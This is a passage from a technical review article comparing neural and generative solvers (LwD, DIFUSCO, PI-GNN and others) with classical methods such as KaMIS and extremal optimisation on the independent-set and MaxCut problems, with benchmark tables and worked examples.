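The versions with classical parts usually ran for longer, which accounts for some of the improvement. But on the smallest graphs, both versions of the tree search took about 1.5 seconds, and the classical parts still made the average set 12% larger. LwD's results worsen much less when its local search is removed.

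Replacing a network with random numbers is a better test than removing it, because the rest of the solver runs as before. If the results stay the same, the other parts of the solver are responsible for them. Böther and colleagues used random numbers only with all the classical parts on or all of them off, so their test cannot show which of those parts makes up for the missing network. Random order is also the weakest possible substitute. A network that beats it may have learned only to prefer nodes of low degree, which minimum-degree greedy does without training.

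### An earlier test with the opposite result

A reviewer had asked for almost the same experiment before the tree search was published. According to NIPS's reviews of *Combinatorial Optimization with Graph Convolutional Networks and Guided Tree Search* (2018), the reviewer wanted a version that used a random order instead of the network, with the same time budget. In their response, Li and colleagues reported that random order with reductions and local search solved 12.7% of the problems. They left this result out of the published paper, which contains a different ablation on SATLIB formulas:

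| Version of the solver | Formulas solved | Average set size |
|---|---|---|
| Single map, no tree search | 18.8% | 425.55 |
| Tree search, network trained without the 32-map loss | 59.2% | 426.52 |
| Full solver without local search | 42.4% | 426.41 |
| Full solver without reductions | 91.0% | 426.81 |
| Full solver on one thread | 98.8% | 426.86 |

These figures are hard to reconcile with the re-test. If the network's output made no difference, changing how it was trained should not have raised the share of solved formulas from 59.2% to 98.8%. Removing the reductions also did much less damage than Böther and colleagues' conclusion would suggest.

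Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of measure. A formula counts as solved only if the independent set is as large as possible, so a set that is one node short counts as a failure. The weakest version in the table solved fewer than a fifth of the formulas, yet its average set was only 0.3% smaller than that of the full solver. Comparing average set sizes could make a useful network look worthless. It is also unclear whether the random version in the 2018 response used the full tree search, as the reviewer had asked. If it tried far fewer solutions, the 12.7% result is weak evidence about the network's value.

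Differences in the code could matter too. According to Intel's code page for the solver, the default program runs without reductions and local search. To add them, users must compile a library from the KaMIS code and edit nine lines. The default program is therefore weaker than the solver in the paper.

Böther and colleagues report that they tried to contact Li and colleagues but could not reach them. The closest thing to an answer is the response to the reviewers, written more than three years before the re-test. Intel has discontinued the project, and its code has been archived since September 2024. The safest reading is that Böther and colleagues could not reproduce the network's benefit with the available code, which is a serious problem for the original claim, but that nobody has explained why the two sets of experiments disagree.

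### LwD on graphs with millions of nodes

The same re-test includes a network that did help. In LwD, short for "learning what to defer", the network labels all undecided nodes at once, marking each as in the set, out of it, or undecided for now. If two neighbours are both labelled "in", the solver returns them to the undecided group, and it then rules out every neighbour of a selected node. Easy decisions come first and simplify the harder ones. Training rewards growth of the set, with a bonus for varied solutions.

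When Böther and colleagues replaced this network's output with random values, the results got worse, and they attributed LwD's competitive solutions to the network. Their work is therefore evidence against one trained network, and does not show that networks in general cannot guide a search for independent sets. *Theoretical Challenges in Learning for Branch-and-Cut* (2026) shows that, in exact tree search, learning to imitate local scores can lead to search trees exponentially larger than the best ones. This result is similarly limited because it concerns one common way of training such guides.

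Ahn and colleagues made a bolder claim, that LwD could beat KaMIS on sparse graphs with up to two million nodes. They trained LwD on graphs of 400 to 500 nodes. On a Barabási-Albert graph with two million nodes, it found an independent set of 915,887 nodes in 276 seconds, while KaMIS found one of 909,988 in 3,637 seconds. LwD found a set 0.6% larger and was 13 times faster, not counting training.

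Much of this advantage probably comes from the time limit. Ahn and colleagues gave KaMIS 1,000 seconds, but it often overran because its preparatory work on the graph took so long, which left little or no time for the search. Their results on Watts-Strogatz graphs, which are rings of locally connected nodes with some edges rewired at random, fit this explanation. LwD selected 31.0% of the nodes at every size, while KaMIS selected 31.5% at half a million nodes but only 30.4% at one million and 30.2% at two million. The best possible share should hardly change with size, because larger graphs of this type have the same local structure, so KaMIS seems to have run out of time on the larger ones.

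Böther and colleagues repeated the comparison on graphs of 0.5 to 5 million nodes and, according to Wu and colleagues' summary, found that the two solvers performed similarly. This contradicts the general claim that LwD is better on huge sparse graphs, but it does not quite refute the original measurements. The independent sets in the original study cover a smaller share of the nodes, which suggests that its graphs were denser, and KaMIS's reductions usually remove less from denser graphs. LwD may still be the better choice on such graphs when a good solution is needed within a few minutes.

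## Generative and reinforcement-learning solvers against KaMIS on independent sets

Several newer solvers use diffusion models and other generative methods. In a study published in Transactions on Machine Learning Research in April 2026, Wu and colleagues compared five newer GPU-based solvers with minimum-degree greedy and KaMIS. They also included LwD, the only solver whose network had helped in the re-test by Böther and colleagues. ReduMIS, the stronger variant of KaMIS, found the largest sets or came within 1% of them in every setting. On large graphs from a family known to be hard, all four learned solvers in the study did worse than greedy.

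### How KaMIS works

*Fast local search for the maximum independent set problem* (Andrade, Resende and Werneck, 2012) introduced the local search at the core of KaMIS. Its basic step removes one node from the independent set and inserts two, like the swap of U for a and b on the six-node graph. To find a swap, the program lists, for each selected node, the neighbours that have no other selected neighbour. If two nodes on that list have no edge between them, they can replace the selected node. When the current set is {U, c, d}, the list for U contains a and b but not V, which also has c and d as neighbours. The program can find a swap, or establish that none exists, in time proportional to the number of edges.

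When no swap remains, the program forces a node into the set and removes its neighbours from it. It usually forces in only one node, preferring those that have been outside the longest. This may temporarily shrink the set, as with the cut in the MaxCut example, before further swaps enlarge it.

OnlineMIS, one of two KaMIS variants, is built for speed. Dahlum, Lamm and colleagues (2016) presented it in *Accelerating Local Search for the Maximum Independent Set Problem*. It applies only the simplest reductions, during the search. It also sets aside the 1% of nodes with the highest degrees, because they rarely belong to a large independent set. Unlike a true reduction, this shortcut can rule out the best solution.

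ReduMIS is slower and more thorough. Lamm, Sanders and colleagues (2015), in *Finding Near-Optimal Independent Sets at Scale*, describe a cycle of four steps:

1. Shrink the graph to a kernel with a large collection of reductions.
2. Build many independent sets on the kernel with greedy algorithms, then repeatedly combine two of them and improve the result by local search.
3. Take the best set found, keep the tenth of its nodes with the lowest degrees, and delete these nodes and their neighbours from the graph.
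4. Return to step 1, since the deletions often make new reductions possible.

To combine two sets, the program looks for a separator, a small group of nodes whose removal leaves two parts with no edges between them. It then takes one set's nodes from the first part and the other set's nodes from the second. On the six-node graph, U separates {a, b} from {V, c, d}. Combining the three-node sets {a, b, V} and {U, c, d} takes a and b from the first and c and d from the second, which gives the maximum of four nodes.

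How much the reductions help depends on the graph. They shrank a European road network from about 18 million nodes to 11,879 but did little on large meshes. ReduMIS is also not the best classical method for every graph. On one mesh of about 1.09 million nodes, Andrade and colleagues' local search alone found independent sets averaging 480,942 nodes, compared with 480,072 for ReduMIS.

### The six GPU-based solvers

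LwD, described in the previous section, decides many nodes at once and defers the harder ones. LTFT, introduced in *Let the Flows Tell* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2023), adds one node at a time and rules out its neighbours, as a greedy algorithm does, but a neural network chooses the node. The network is trained as a GFlowNet, which learns to produce solutions with probabilities proportional to a reward. The reward grows exponentially with the size of the set, so larger sets should come up more often.

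DIFUSCO and DiffUCO are the two diffusion models. In *DIFUSCO*, Sun and Yang (2023) wrote known solutions as lists of 0s and 1s, flipped entries at random, and trained a network to recover the originals. In the abstract, they claim to beat earlier neural solvers on the SATLIB graphs, but they do not claim to beat KaMIS. DiffUCO, introduced in *A Diffusion Model Framework for Unsupervised Neural Combinatorial Optimization* (2024), needs no solved examples because its training directly rewards outputs that score well on the problem's objective.

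The other two solvers, iSCO and PCQO, use GPUs but are not trained on graphs. iSCO is a form of simulated annealing that uses gradients to pick promising changes and can process many graphs in parallel. PCQO applies gradient descent to a loss function like PI-GNN's, but without a neural network. Its loss function has an extra term that rewards selecting pairs of nodes with no edge between them.

### Design of the comparison

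Wu and colleagues used Erdős-Rényi and Barabási-Albert graphs with 100 to 10,000 nodes and a wide range of densities. They added two sets of RB graphs, which encode random constraint problems and are considered hard, and two collections of real-world networks. Each Erdős-Rényi or Barabási-Albert setting had eight test graphs, and each real-world collection had 100.

The learned solvers trained on 4,000 graphs per setting, normally of the same size and density as the test graphs, which should help them. Each learned solver and minimum-degree greedy produced 20 solutions per graph and kept the best.

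KaMIS ran on one CPU thread for up to 24 hours. The GPU solvers could run for up to 96 hours, including any training, on one 80 GB Nvidia A100, except DiffUCO, which could use four. ReduMIS took at most 75 minutes on graphs of up to 3,000 nodes.

With such generous limits, the study compares set sizes but provides little evidence about speed. Once trained, a network can be much faster than KaMIS. In Zhang and colleagues' own experiments, LTFT took about four minutes on a test set of large RB graphs, while KaMIS took two hours. This speed advantage matters only if the network finds larger sets than minimum-degree greedy, which is also fast and needs no training. Zhang and colleagues did not make that comparison for independent sets, although they compared LTFT with greedy algorithms on their other three problems.

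### Results on random graphs

The table gives average set sizes. An asterisk means training did not finish, and a dagger marks results that Wu and colleagues label as out-of-distribution.

| Solver | 1,000 nodes, degree 30 | 1,000 nodes, degree 100 | 3,000 nodes, degree 30 | 3,000 nodes, degree 100 | Large RB graphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum-degree greedy | 151.00 | 60.63 | 451.88 | 183.63 | 39.16 |
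| OnlineMIS | 158.88 | 64.75 | 480.88 | 194.38 | 42.66 |
| ReduMIS | 163.75 | 66.63 | 493.13 | 201.50 | 42.95 |
| iSCO | 163.50 | 66.50 | 491.62 | 200.38 | 41.53 |
| PCQO | 158.63 | 60.13 | 464.25 | 185.63 | 39.62 |
| LwD | 158.38 | 63.88 | 473.25 | 190.75* | 32.55 |
| LTFT | 150.00 | 60.88 | 449.00 | 184.00 | 38.32 |
| DIFUSCO | 143.75 | 55.38 | 413.38 | 171.38 | 36.22 |
| DiffUCO | 152.55† | 63.55† | 459.57† | 194.07† | 38.91 |

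The first four columns show results on Erdős-Rényi graphs. LwD and DiffUCO beat greedy on all of them, LTFT roughly matches it, and DIFUSCO does much worse. At 3,000 nodes and degree 30, ReduMIS finds independent sets about 4% larger than LwD's and 19% larger than DIFUSCO's. DIFUSCO was trained on ReduMIS's solutions, so it was unlikely to outperform ReduMIS.

On the large RB graphs, which have 800 to 1,200 nodes, every learned solver falls below greedy, DiffUCO by less than 1% and LwD by 17%. Wu and colleagues call LwD the best of the learned solvers, which fits most of the Erdős-Rényi results but not these. The LTFT results agree fairly well with the original paper by Zhang and colleagues, which reported 37.48 for LTFT and 43.15 for KaMIS on its large RB graphs, a gap of 13%.

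### Where the gap narrows or reverses

iSCO nearly ties with ReduMIS on most of these graphs, and at 300 nodes and degree 10 it is slightly ahead, with 94.75 nodes against 94.38. Its main limitation is memory. It could not run at 3,000 nodes and degree 1,000, or at 10,000 nodes once the degree reached 100. Since iSCO has no trained parameters, its success is evidence for annealing on GPUs, not for learning.

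Most solvers differ little on small or sparse graphs. LwD comes within 1% of ReduMIS on graphs of 100 and 300 nodes with an average degree of 10. On Barabási-Albert graphs of 3,000 nodes in which each new node makes five connections, DIFUSCO finds independent sets averaging 1,254.38 nodes, compared with 1,257.13 for ReduMIS.

The real-world collections are too easy to separate the methods. On sparse networks from Reddit, greedy, OnlineMIS, iSCO and LwD all find independent sets averaging 350.73 nodes, while ReduMIS averages 350.66. On small, dense collaboration networks, DIFUSCO has the highest average, 8.75, and ReduMIS has 8.70. Wu and colleagues could not find enough harder real graphs for training, so the main argument against learned solvers on real networks is the computation they require.

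Learned solvers beat greedy most clearly on very dense Barabási-Albert graphs. Each of these graphs starts with m unconnected nodes, and each new node connects to m existing ones. The starting nodes become hubs but never connect to each other. In graphs with 300 nodes and m = 50, the starting nodes form an independent set of 50, which LwD, DIFUSCO and DiffUCO all find on every test graph. Greedy averages only 38 because it favours nodes of low degree. ReduMIS also finds all 50, so the networks have no advantage over KaMIS here, but they have clearly learned something other than the greedy rule.

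### How far the comparison can be trusted

Some of the weakest results come from networks with limited or mismatched training. On graphs with 1,000 nodes and degree 300, LwD had completed only 1,500 of its 20,000 training steps when time ran out. Its independent sets averaged 19.12 nodes, compared with 22.25 for greedy. DiffUCO averaged 18.36 on the same graphs, but it had trained on graphs of degree 100. These two results show that training takes a lot of compute, but they are weak evidence of how good the solvers could become.

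The limit of 3,000 nodes for learned solvers is also partly due to the design. Wu and colleagues normally trained on graphs as large as the test graphs, which takes a lot of time and GPU memory. Ahn and colleagues avoided this by training LwD on graphs much smaller than their largest test graphs.

Most solvers also ran with their default settings, which can affect how they rank. In the preprint by Wu and colleagues, PCQO did worse than greedy on graphs with 3,000 nodes and degree 30, finding independent sets of 442.38 nodes. For the journal version, they tuned PCQO separately for each type of graph, and it did better than greedy, with 464.25. *Scalable Discrete Diffusion Samplers* (2025), which introduces a successor to DiffUCO, similarly reports higher scores for DiffUCO than the original paper did, partly because of a different computing budget. Wu and colleagues did not test the successor.

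A few numbers also look wrong. An average of eight whole numbers must be a multiple of 1/8, but DiffUCO's Erdős-Rényi averages, such as 311.67 and 459.57, are not. They may be averages over all 20 samples instead of the best one, which would understate DiffUCO's performance. The main table's greedy result at 300 nodes and degree 10, 77.50, is probably too low, which would favor the learned solvers in the comparison. The figures for added local search imply a starting value of about 91.6.

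None of this is likely to overturn the main result. The large RB graphs have no unfinished or out-of-distribution runs, and DiffUCO would need about 10% more nodes there to match ReduMIS, whereas tuning improved PCQO by about 5%. A similar gain could easily lift DiffUCO and LTFT above greedy, so it is less certain that they rank just below greedy than that they rank well below KaMIS.

### Comparing solutions with the greedy rule

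LTFT chooses nodes one at a time, so Wu and colleagues could check each choice against minimum-degree greedy, which always picks a node of the smallest remaining degree. After many hours of training, LTFT mostly followed this simple rule. It did so in more than 85% of steps on most Erdős-Rényi graphs with an average degree of at least 30, and in more than 75% on large, fairly dense Barabási-Albert graphs. Where it followed the rule less often, it generally found smaller sets than greedy.

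Other solvers return a finished set with no natural order. For these, Wu and colleagues devised a procedure called serialisation, which puts the nodes of a set I in the order that a greedy algorithm would be most likely to choose them:

```
L ← empty list
while I is not empty:
    v ← a node of I with the fewest remaining neighbours in G
    add v to the end of L
    delete v and all its neighbours from G
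    delete v from I
return L
```

At each step, they checked whether v also had the smallest degree of all the nodes left in G, including those outside I. Because ties can change the order, they repeated the procedure 100 times and kept the order with the most matches. They then calculated the percentage of matches in each third of the list.

A graph of seven nodes shows how a good solution can depart from the greedy rule. Three nodes p, q and r have no edges between them. Three others form a triangle, and the seventh node is w. Each of p, q and r has an edge to w and to every corner of the triangle. Greedy starts with w, which has the smallest degree, and thereby loses p, q and r. It can then add only one corner of the triangle, for a total of two nodes, although {p, q, r} has three. The table serialises this set and the set {U, c, d} from the six-node graph:

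| Set | Step | Node | Its degree | Smallest degree left | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {p, q, r} | 1 | p | 4 | 3 | no |
| | 2 | q | 0 | 0 | yes |
| | 3 | r | 0 | 0 | yes |
| {U, c, d} | 1 | c | 1 | 1 | yes |
| | 2 | d | 0 | 0 | yes |
| | 3 | U | 2 | 1 | no |

The maximum set {p, q, r} breaks the greedy rule once at the start and follows it afterwards. OnlineMIS, ReduMIS, iSCO and LwD show the same pattern on most of the random graphs, with few matches in the first third of the list, many in the second, and almost nothing but matches in the last. DIFUSCO and PCQO have low percentages of matches throughout, particularly on Erdős-Rényi graphs. Wu and colleagues suggest that these two use the greedy rule too little, while LTFT relies on it too much.

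However, the high percentages at the end are partly automatic. If no further node could be added to the set, only the chosen node and its neighbours remain in the last step. If one of those neighbours has a smaller degree than the chosen node, it must lack an edge to another neighbour, and the two could replace the chosen node. A set with no such swaps left therefore always matches at the last step. The set {U, c, d} fails there because a and b can replace U. KaMIS makes every such swap it finds, so its local search naturally produces a good match near the end.

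The early choices are more interesting because that is where a solver has to improve on greedy. Serialisation shows that the best solvers depart from the greedy rule early, but not how they choose the other nodes. Wu and colleagues suggest using a learned model to choose a small first group of nodes and greedy to complete the set, but they did not test this combination.

### Adding local search to the other solvers

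If a solution has many mismatches near the end, local search should be able to improve it. Wu and colleagues checked this by applying the swap of one node for two to the finished solutions. These are the results at 3,000 nodes and degree 30:

| Solver | Before local search | After local search |
|---|---|---|
| DIFUSCO | 413.38 | 442.75 |
| LTFT | 449.00 | 454.38 |
| Minimum-degree greedy | 451.88 | 456.12 |
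| PCQO | 464.25 | 469.75 |
| LwD | 473.25 | 474.00 |
| iSCO | 491.62 | 491.62 |

Adding a short local search helps DIFUSCO by far the most, by about 29 nodes, but its sets are still smaller than those greedy finds without local search. LwD gains less than one node, and iSCO gains nothing. ReduMIS reaches 493.13 on the same graphs, and these solvers remain below that even with the local search.

The added search stops as soon as no swap remains. OnlineMIS uses the same swaps but repeatedly perturbs its solution and searches again, reaching 480.88. Testing whether a learned solution is a useful starting point would require giving it to KaMIS and comparing the result with an ordinary KaMIS run of the same length.

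### What the results imply for the limit of fast algorithms

The KaMIS results are also relevant to the theoretical barrier mentioned earlier, which is n ln(d)/d nodes, about half the maximum. Researchers conjecture that, for very large n and d, no polynomial-time algorithm can find independent sets larger than this by any fixed percentage.

Wu and colleagues divided the set sizes they found by this number. With a million nodes and an average degree of 100,

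n ln(d)/d = 1,000,000 × 4.605 / 100 ≈ 46,052

Random greedy found 46,161 nodes, a ratio of 1.00, which closely matches the theory's prediction. ReduMIS found 66,540, a ratio of 1.44. Its ratio stayed above 1.2 across the graphs tested, which at first sight seems to violate the conjectured limit.

The conjecture, however, concerns only the limit as the degree grows without bound. A more precise formula for the maximum is (2n/d)(ln d − ln ln d + 1 − ln 2), which gives about 67,700 nodes here. This formula is still approximate at degree 100, but it suggests that the maximum is about 1.47 times n ln(d)/d, rather than twice n ln(d)/d. A ratio of 1.44 therefore means that ReduMIS came close to the best possible result on these graphs, but it is not enough to determine whether any fast algorithm can keep such a lead when d is enormous. A related theorem behind the conjecture assumes d > e²⁰, or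 about 485 million.

Wu and colleagues became more cautious about this point over time. In their preprint, they said their results appeared to refute the conjecture. In a later abstract, they described it as either false or inapplicable at practical sizes, and in the final paper they claim only that it is inapplicable at those sizes. That claim is well supported, so a theoretical barrier for very large degrees is no reason to expect classical solvers to stop at n ln(d)/d on graphs small enough to store.

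## The physics-inspired network against spin flips and extremal optimisation on MaxCut

Two years before PI-GNN appeared, *Experimental performance of graph neural networks on random instances of max-cut* (Yao, Bandeira and Villar, 2019) compared a graph neural network with two older methods on random regular graphs of up to 500 nodes. The network roughly matched semidefinite programming, the method behind Goemans and Williamson's 88% guarantee, but a local search called extremal optimisation beat both. Schuetz and colleagues cited this study when they tested PI-GNN on MaxCut, but the only other solver they ran on random regular graphs was the Goemans-Williamson algorithm. Stefan Boettcher, a physicist who helped invent extremal optimisation, then found that a very simple local search nearly matches PI-GNN and that a slightly longer one beats it.

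### MaxCut as the energy of a system of spins

Physicists know MaxCut in a different form. Each node carries a spin, a tiny magnet that points up or down, written sᵢ = +1 or −1. In an antiferromagnet, neighbouring spins prefer to point in opposite directions, and the energy is

E = Σ sᵢsⱼ

where the sum runs over all edges. If the up spins form one group and the down spins the other, an edge that crosses contributes −1 and any other edge contributes +1. For a graph with m edges, this gives

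cut = (m − E)/2

so the state of lowest energy, called the ground state, is the maximum cut. On the six-node graph of the first section, the best cut has an energy of −5 and the local optimum with four crossing edges has an energy of −3. A random split, which cuts half the edges on average, has an average energy of zero.

*Conjecture on the maximum cut and bisection width in random regular graphs* (Zdeborová and Boettcher, 2009) lists a predicted ground-state energy of −1.2723 per node for large random 3-regular graphs. A 3-regular graph with n nodes has 1.5n edges, so the predicted maximum cut is (1.5n + 1.2723n)/2, or about 1.386n. The prediction comes from a non-rigorous calculation, but *The Ising antiferromagnet and max cut on random regular graphs* (Coja-Oghlan, Loick and colleagues, 2020) proves that the maximum cut almost never exceeds this when n is large. *RSB bounds on the maximum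 cut* (Harangi, 2025) lowers this upper bound very slightly, to 92.386% of the edges, which still rounds to 1.386n. The evidence that cuts of nearly this size exist is mostly numerical, and much of it comes from extremal optimisation.

### Extremal optimisation

The method borrows from a model of evolution in which the least fit species keeps changing and disturbs its neighbours. For MaxCut, a node's fitness is minus the number of its edges that do not cross. The version that Boettcher and Percus, in *Optimization with Extremal Dynamics*, recommend works as follows:

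1. Start from any split and save it as the best so far.
2. Rank the nodes from the worst fitness to the best, breaking ties at random.
3. Draw a rank k with probability proportional to k^(−τ), and move the node at that rank to the other group, even if the cut shrinks.
4. Update the fitness of that node and its neighbours. If the cut is the largest yet, save it.
5. Return to step 2 until time runs out, then output the saved split.

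The parameter τ sets the bias towards moving badly placed nodes. At τ = 0 the search is a random walk. At very large τ it always moves the worst node and can get trapped, as in the six-node graph. In the local optimum, both hubs, U and V, are on the left, and the edge between them is the only one that does not cross. If V moves to the right, it has two edges that do not cross, more than any other node, so the search moves it straight back. The search then moves U or V to the right again, and the cycle repeats forever.

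At τ = 1.4, the first three of the six ranks have probabilities of 52%, 20% and 11%. Node v still moves straight back about half the time, but c and d hold the second and third ranks, so there is a 31% chance that one of them moves instead. If c moves, d has a 36% chance of moving next, and that move completes the cut of five edges. The search doesn't stop there. It keeps moving nodes whether or not the cut improves, so it has to save the best split.

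### What Yao and colleagues measured

Yao and colleagues' network had 30 layers. For each setting, they trained it on 5,000 graphs of the same size and degree as the test graphs, without solved examples. They trained one version with a smooth loss, as in PI-GNN, and the other with reinforcement learning. Semidefinite programming replaces each spin with a unit vector, pushes the vectors of neighbouring nodes as far apart as possible, and then separates them into two groups with a random plane. Yao and colleagues kept the best of 500 planes. For extremal optimisation, they made 10,000 flips per node and kept the better of two runs.

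They scored each cut by

P = (cut/n − d/4) / √(d/4)

A random split cuts about nd/4 edges, so it scores zero. P is also minus the energy per node divided by √d. For very large graphs of very high degree, the best possible score is about 0.763. These are the average scores at 500 nodes:

| Degree | Network, smooth loss | Network, reinforcement learning | Semidefinite programming | Extremal optimisation |
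|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.707 | 0.693 | 0.702 | 0.727 |
| 5 | 0.701 | 0.668 | 0.690 | 0.737 |
| 10 | 0.670 | 0.599 | 0.682 | 0.735 |
| 20 | 0.614 | 0.626 | 0.674 | 0.732 |

The network performs about as well as semidefinite programming at low degrees but worse at degree 20. Extremal optimisation performs best at every degree, and its results hardly change with the degree. Yao and colleagues report that it also needed the least computation of the three. They expected that a better architecture or better settings would improve the network.

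Their score was useful for later work because it makes differences between solvers easy to see. At degree 20, the better network's score is 14% below that of extremal optimisation, while its cut is less than 4% smaller. *Graph Neural Networks for Maximum Constraint Satisfaction* (2019) used the same score to test another network, RUN-CSP. Schuetz and colleagues instead reported raw cut sizes and their ratio to an upper bound.

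### Simple flips against PI-GNN

On random 3-regular graphs with n nodes, PI-GNN found cuts of about 1.28n edges, which Schuetz and colleagues described as at least 0.9 of the upper bound. Boettcher (2022), in *Inability of a graph neural network heuristic to outperform greedy algorithms*, compared this with plain descent, which starts from a random split and makes improving flips until none remain. Flipping a node enlarges the cut when at least two of its three edges are uncut.

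The search typically stopped after about 0.4n flips, and its cuts were almost as large as PI-GNN's. Boettcher ran it overnight on a laptop for graphs of up to 100,000 nodes, averaging the results over at least 1,000 graphs of each size.

He then let the search continue for another 5n flips, each time choosing one of the least stable nodes even if the flip did not improve the cut. This resembles a short, crude version of extremal optimisation, and its running time still grows linearly with the size of the graph. It came within about 6% of the predicted ground-state energy, while PI-GNN was more than 15% away at every graph size.

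A gap of more than 15% seems hard to square with a cut of at least 0.9 of the upper bound, but both figures describe the same cuts. On a 3-regular graph, the energy per node is 1.5 − 2 × cut/n. PI-GNN's 1.28n therefore gives

1.5 − 2 × 1.28 = −1.06

PI-GNN's energy of −1.06 per spin falls 17% short of the predicted ground state's −1.2723, while its cut of 1.28n edges is 92% of the best cut's 1.386n. Both percentages reflect the same shortfall of about 0.106n edges. The 17% is relative to the 0.636n edges by which the best cut exceeds a random split, and the 92% is relative to all 1.386n edges of the best cut, including the 0.75n that a random split cuts on average.

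| Method | Cut per node | Share of predicted maximum cut | Energy per node | Shortfall in energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random split | 0.75 | 54% | 0 | 100% |
| PI-GNN, original network | 1.28 | 92% | −1.06 | 17% |
| PI-GNN with GraphSAGE | 1.337 | 96% | −1.17 | 8% |
| Descent and 5n further flips | about 1.35 | 97% | about −1.20 | about 6% |
| Predicted optimum | 1.386 | 100% | −1.272 | 0% |

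The same conversion at degree 5, where PI-GNN cut about 1.93n edges, gives a shortfall of about 19%. The upper bound that Schuetz and colleagues used comes from a formula for high degrees and is nearly 2% too high at degree 3. This makes PI-GNN look slightly worse than it is, so the bound does not explain the flattering impression.

The original PI-GNN result is also below two mathematically proven figures for cut size. Kardoš, Kráľ and Volec (2011) proved in *Maximum edge-cuts in cubic graphs with large girth* that large random 3-regular graphs almost always have a cut of at least 1.33008n. Their proof analyses a randomised procedure that colours nodes red or blue over many rounds, with probabilities that depend on their neighbours' colours. They also cite a 1990 proof that every 3-regular graph without short cycles has a cut of about 1.286n.

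### The plot against 1/n

Plots of raw cut size against n show nearly straight, rising lines for all these methods, which makes them hard to tell apart. Boettcher instead plotted energy per node against 1/n. Extending a method's points to 1/n = 0 gives the energy it would reach on an infinitely large graph. PI-GNN and plain descent reach similar energies there, both far from the predicted optimum.

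The reference points came from extremal optimisation runs that Boettcher had published years earlier in *Numerical Results for Ground States of Spin Glasses on Bethe Lattices*. They gave an average energy per node of −1.2542 at 256 nodes and −1.2673 at 2,048 nodes. The distance to the large-n limit shrank roughly as 1/n^(2/3), so multiplying n by 8, from 256 to 2,048, should divide the distance by 4. The drop of 0.0131 is therefore three quarters of the original distance, which leaves 0.0044 and puts the limit at −1.2717. Boettcher's fit to all the sizes gave −1.2719 ± 0.0005, in good agreement with theory.

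These runs used spin glasses, in which each edge is randomly set to favour equal or opposite spins, rather than MaxCut instances. Zdeborová and Boettcher argue that on random regular graphs, spin glasses and MaxCut have the same ground-state energy per node in the limit of large n, though not at every finite size. This is a conjecture, but the theorems on the maximum cut support the same value from one side.

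### The reply and Boettcher's answer

In March 2023, Schuetz and colleagues replied by replacing the original network with GraphSAGE, as they did in their reply to Angelini and Ricci-Tersenghi. This raised the average cut on 3-regular graphs of 10,000 to 100,000 nodes from 1.28n to 1.337n, which clearly beats plain descent. In a revised version of his comment, Boettcher answered with the search that makes the 5n further flips, which also beat GraphSAGE. Schuetz and colleagues acknowledged that this search was about 2% better.

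They also objected that Boettcher had ignored their results on Gset, a standard collection of MaxCut graphs. The complaint is fair, because he accused them of leaving out state-of-the-art comparisons and their Gset table includes two strong local searches, Breakout Local Search and a tabu search. But the table doesn't help PI-GNN much, since both searches found larger cuts than it did on all seven graphs. PI-GNN beat a semidefinite solver on four of them.

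Schuetz and colleagues describe PI-GNN as typically within about 1% of the best published cuts, but they measure the shortfall as a share of all the edges in the graph. On the graph G14, PI-GNN cut 3,026 of 4,694 edges, and the best known cut has 3,064. The shortfall of 38 edges is 0.8% of the total, but 5% of the 717 edges by which the best cut exceeds a random split. Over the seven graphs, this second measure ranges from 2% to 8%. On G49, PI-GNN missed 82 of the 6,000 edges. The best cut includes all of them, and a program can find it by starting at any node and putting each node on the opposite side from its neighbours.

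Evidence on MaxCut suggests the opposite of another claim the reply repeats, that PI-GNN can beat greedy methods on dense graphs. Krutský and colleagues compared their improved PI-GNN with the Goemans-Williamson algorithm on graphs of 100 nodes. PI-GNN reached 97 to 98% of the algorithm's result on graphs of low degree, but only 71 to 72% on graphs of high degree. For comparison, a random split of a large 20-regular graph achieves about 75% of the maximum cut.

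Schuetz and colleagues say that PI-GNN handles a million nodes in about 15 minutes, while extremal optimisation becomes slow above 100,000. This is true of the runs behind Boettcher's reference data, which needed on the order of n³ flips, but he used those runs to locate the optimum, not to propose a method for large graphs. Boettcher and Percus report good results from much shorter runs on a related partitioning problem with graphs of around 100,000 nodes. The search that beats GraphSAGE needs about 5.4 million flips at a million nodes, and each flip changes the fitness of only four nodes, so a compiled program should finish in seconds.

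Some of these disagreements concern only the measure. Energy and cut size always rank solvers in the same order on a given graph. If only the number of crossing edges matters, using the original PI-GNN loses 8%. The 17% gap in energy is more useful for judging how much a solver improves on a random partition. The dispute about the 1/n axis is similar. Schuetz and colleagues object that it places graphs of 10,000 and a million nodes at almost the same point and so hides how well a solver scales. This is true, but the 17% gap is visible without that axis.

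The spin-flip results concern the algorithm itself and hold under either measure. Plain descent nearly ties with the original network, and the longer search beats both versions of the network. Switching to GraphSAGE also changes the algorithm, and it more than halves the original network's shortfall. The reply does not include a test in which PI-GNN beats a comparable local search on MaxCut.

### Deeper networks on the same graphs

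PI-GNN has only two layers, and later work suggests that networks this shallow are a poor choice for MaxCut. George and Cantwell (2026), in *Graph neural networks and the energetic cavity method for combinatorial optimization*, trained networks of different depths on random 3-regular graphs with 8,192 nodes. Their baseline, which has no trained parameters, repeatedly subtracts the average of the neighbours' values from each node's value, then assigns nodes to groups by sign. Shallow networks did worse than this baseline. Networks with 16 layers were competitive, but much deeper ones did no better than chance.

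The baseline is equivalent to a very deep network with fixed weights, so good weights exist and training had failed to find them. When George and Cantwell started training from those weights, a 256-layer network clearly beat the baseline. They did better still with a network built around min-sum, a classical method in which neighbouring nodes exchange estimates of how much energy each choice would add. Simulated annealing was still generally as good for the same amount of computation.

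*Whither quantum advantage?* (Morone, Rawat and Sels, 2026) analyses VIRAL, a much smaller trained rule that comes close to the optimum. Each node holds a unit vector with a random initial sign. In every round the vector rotates by angles that depend partly on its neighbours, and its final direction decides the node's group. With 32 rounds the rule has 65 parameters, which Morone and colleagues trained once on random graphs of a million nodes. They showed with 99.99999% statistical confidence that it cuts on average at least 91.27% of the edges of any 3-regular graph without cycles shorter than 66 edges. That is about 1.369n edges for n nodes, and the corresponding energy is less than 3% short of the predicted ground-state energy. The running time grows linearly with the number of edges. On random graphs, their results extrapolate to 92.31% for an unlimited number of rounds, within about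 0.3% of the predicted energy. They mainly compare VIRAL with a quantum algorithm, which it beats from four rounds upwards, so how it would perform against annealing or extremal optimisation given the same time remains open.

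## Reinforcement learning against tabu search on MaxCut

Most of the MaxCut networks in the previous section produce a whole cut at once. ECO-DQN instead learns which node to flip next. Its developers compared it with several other methods but not with tabu search, the classical method it most resembles. Nath and Kuhnle made that comparison in 2023. They also replaced ECO-DQN's neural network with a two-input linear formula, which found cuts at least as large as the network's on most of their test graphs.

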